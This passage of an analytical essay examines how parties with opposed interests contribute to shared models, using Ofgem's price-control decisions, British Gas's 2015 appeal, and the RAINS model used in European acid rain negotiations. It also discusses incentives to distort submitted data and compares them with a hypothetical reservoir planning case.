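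Companies still ask for more than they get. Oxera (2025) reports that Ofgem's December 2025 decisions allowed 85% of the spending that companies had requested across three sectors, compared with 84% in the previous round. Its draft decisions had allowed only 74%. As with NICE's drafts, the final decisions were considerably more favourable to the companies. The figures can't show how much of this change came from better evidence and how much from bargaining, or whether the companies needed the 15% that Ofgem disallowed.

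Customers can challenge Ofgem too. In 2015 British Gas, which pays to use the electricity networks, became the first network user to appeal against one of Ofgem's price controls. Oxera's *Electricity distribution* explains that the Competition and Markets Authority partly upheld British Gas's complaint about an adjustment to the menu's rewards and penalties, and reduced the companies' revenue by about £105 million. The reduction was less than 0.4% of the total, but the appeal shows why somebody other than the regulator and the regulated company should be able to contest a model. The town in the reservoir example would need the same right against the river agency.

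The principle behind Ofgem's later approach would suit the reservoir better than the menu would. The parties could let the company supply the submodel for ordinary daily flows, which others can check against rainfall and downstream gauges within months, but give it much less say over q, which nobody can check for decades.

### Acid rain and a model that belonged to no country

The acid rain negotiations come closest to a jointly authored world model, because many governments with opposed interests supplied parts of a single model. Sulphur from power stations crosses borders and damages lakes and forests in other countries. According to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*, the first international step against it, in 1985, did not rely on an integrated model. For the next step, governments used RAINS, a model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis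 (IIASA), which countries on both sides of the Cold War had founded near Vienna in 1972.

RAINS calculates each country's emissions from its energy use. It then estimates where the pollution lands and compares the amount with the critical load, which is the most that the local soil or water can absorb without lasting harm. It then searches for the cheapest combination of cuts across Europe that meets a chosen environmental target. Governments supplied much of the national data, including energy forecasts and maps of critical loads, and IIASA's staff reviewed the figures with national experts.

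A government could gain by distorting its data. Suppose a tonne of sulphur from either of two countries does the same damage to a lake, and the target requires a cut of 100,000 tonnes. The first country can make the cut for €400 a tonne and the second for €600. In the cheapest plan, the first country makes the whole cut for €40 million. If it reports a cost of €700 a tonne instead, the plan assigns the cut to the second country. The first country saves €40 million, and the total cost rises by €20 million. A country that receives pollution from others might instead be tempted to exaggerate how fragile its lakes are.

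RAINS limited some of this distortion by using a common database of pollution-control costs, so a government that claimed to pay far more than others for the same equipment would have had to explain why. Governments had more room to distort forecasts of national energy use, because each could point to its own economic plans.

Participants seem to have trusted the model. IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* reports that many scientific and technical participants saw it as non-partisan and thought it gave all negotiators open access to the same information. Leen Hordijk, who led the project from 1984 to 1987, credits its success to close collaboration between scientists and negotiators. IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, argues that trust grew because the air pollution convention had its own scientific bodies, where researchers and policymakers continuously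 exchanged information.

IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes RAINS as the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement, the 1994 agreement by 35 countries to limit sulphur emissions. IIASA also says that governments could not have negotiated a later agreement on several pollutants without such a model, because there were too many trade-offs to follow.

These accounts come mostly from people who built the model or worked alongside the negotiations, so they are likely to be favourable. Trust in the model also isn't evidence that the data were accurate, since a government that had inflated its energy forecast would have had good reason to praise the model. The studies of banks suggest a better test, which is to compare each country's forecasts with its later emissions and check whether the errors were larger for countries that stood to save more. Researchers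 would have to allow for the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe after 1989, which made many honest forecasts far too high.

Governments may also have had less reason to distort the model than the power company would, because they didn't have to accept its results. They treated the calculated cuts as a starting point for bargaining, and a government that disliked its result could say so openly and ask for a later deadline. In the 1994 agreement, for instance, Britain committed to cutting its sulphur emissions by 50% by 2000, 70% by 2005 and 80% by 2010, which gave it longer to make the larger cuts. At the reservoir, the planner automatically applies the 1% limit to whatever the world model contains. A company that dislikes the certified policy can't bargain in this way, so it has a much stronger reason to distort the model.
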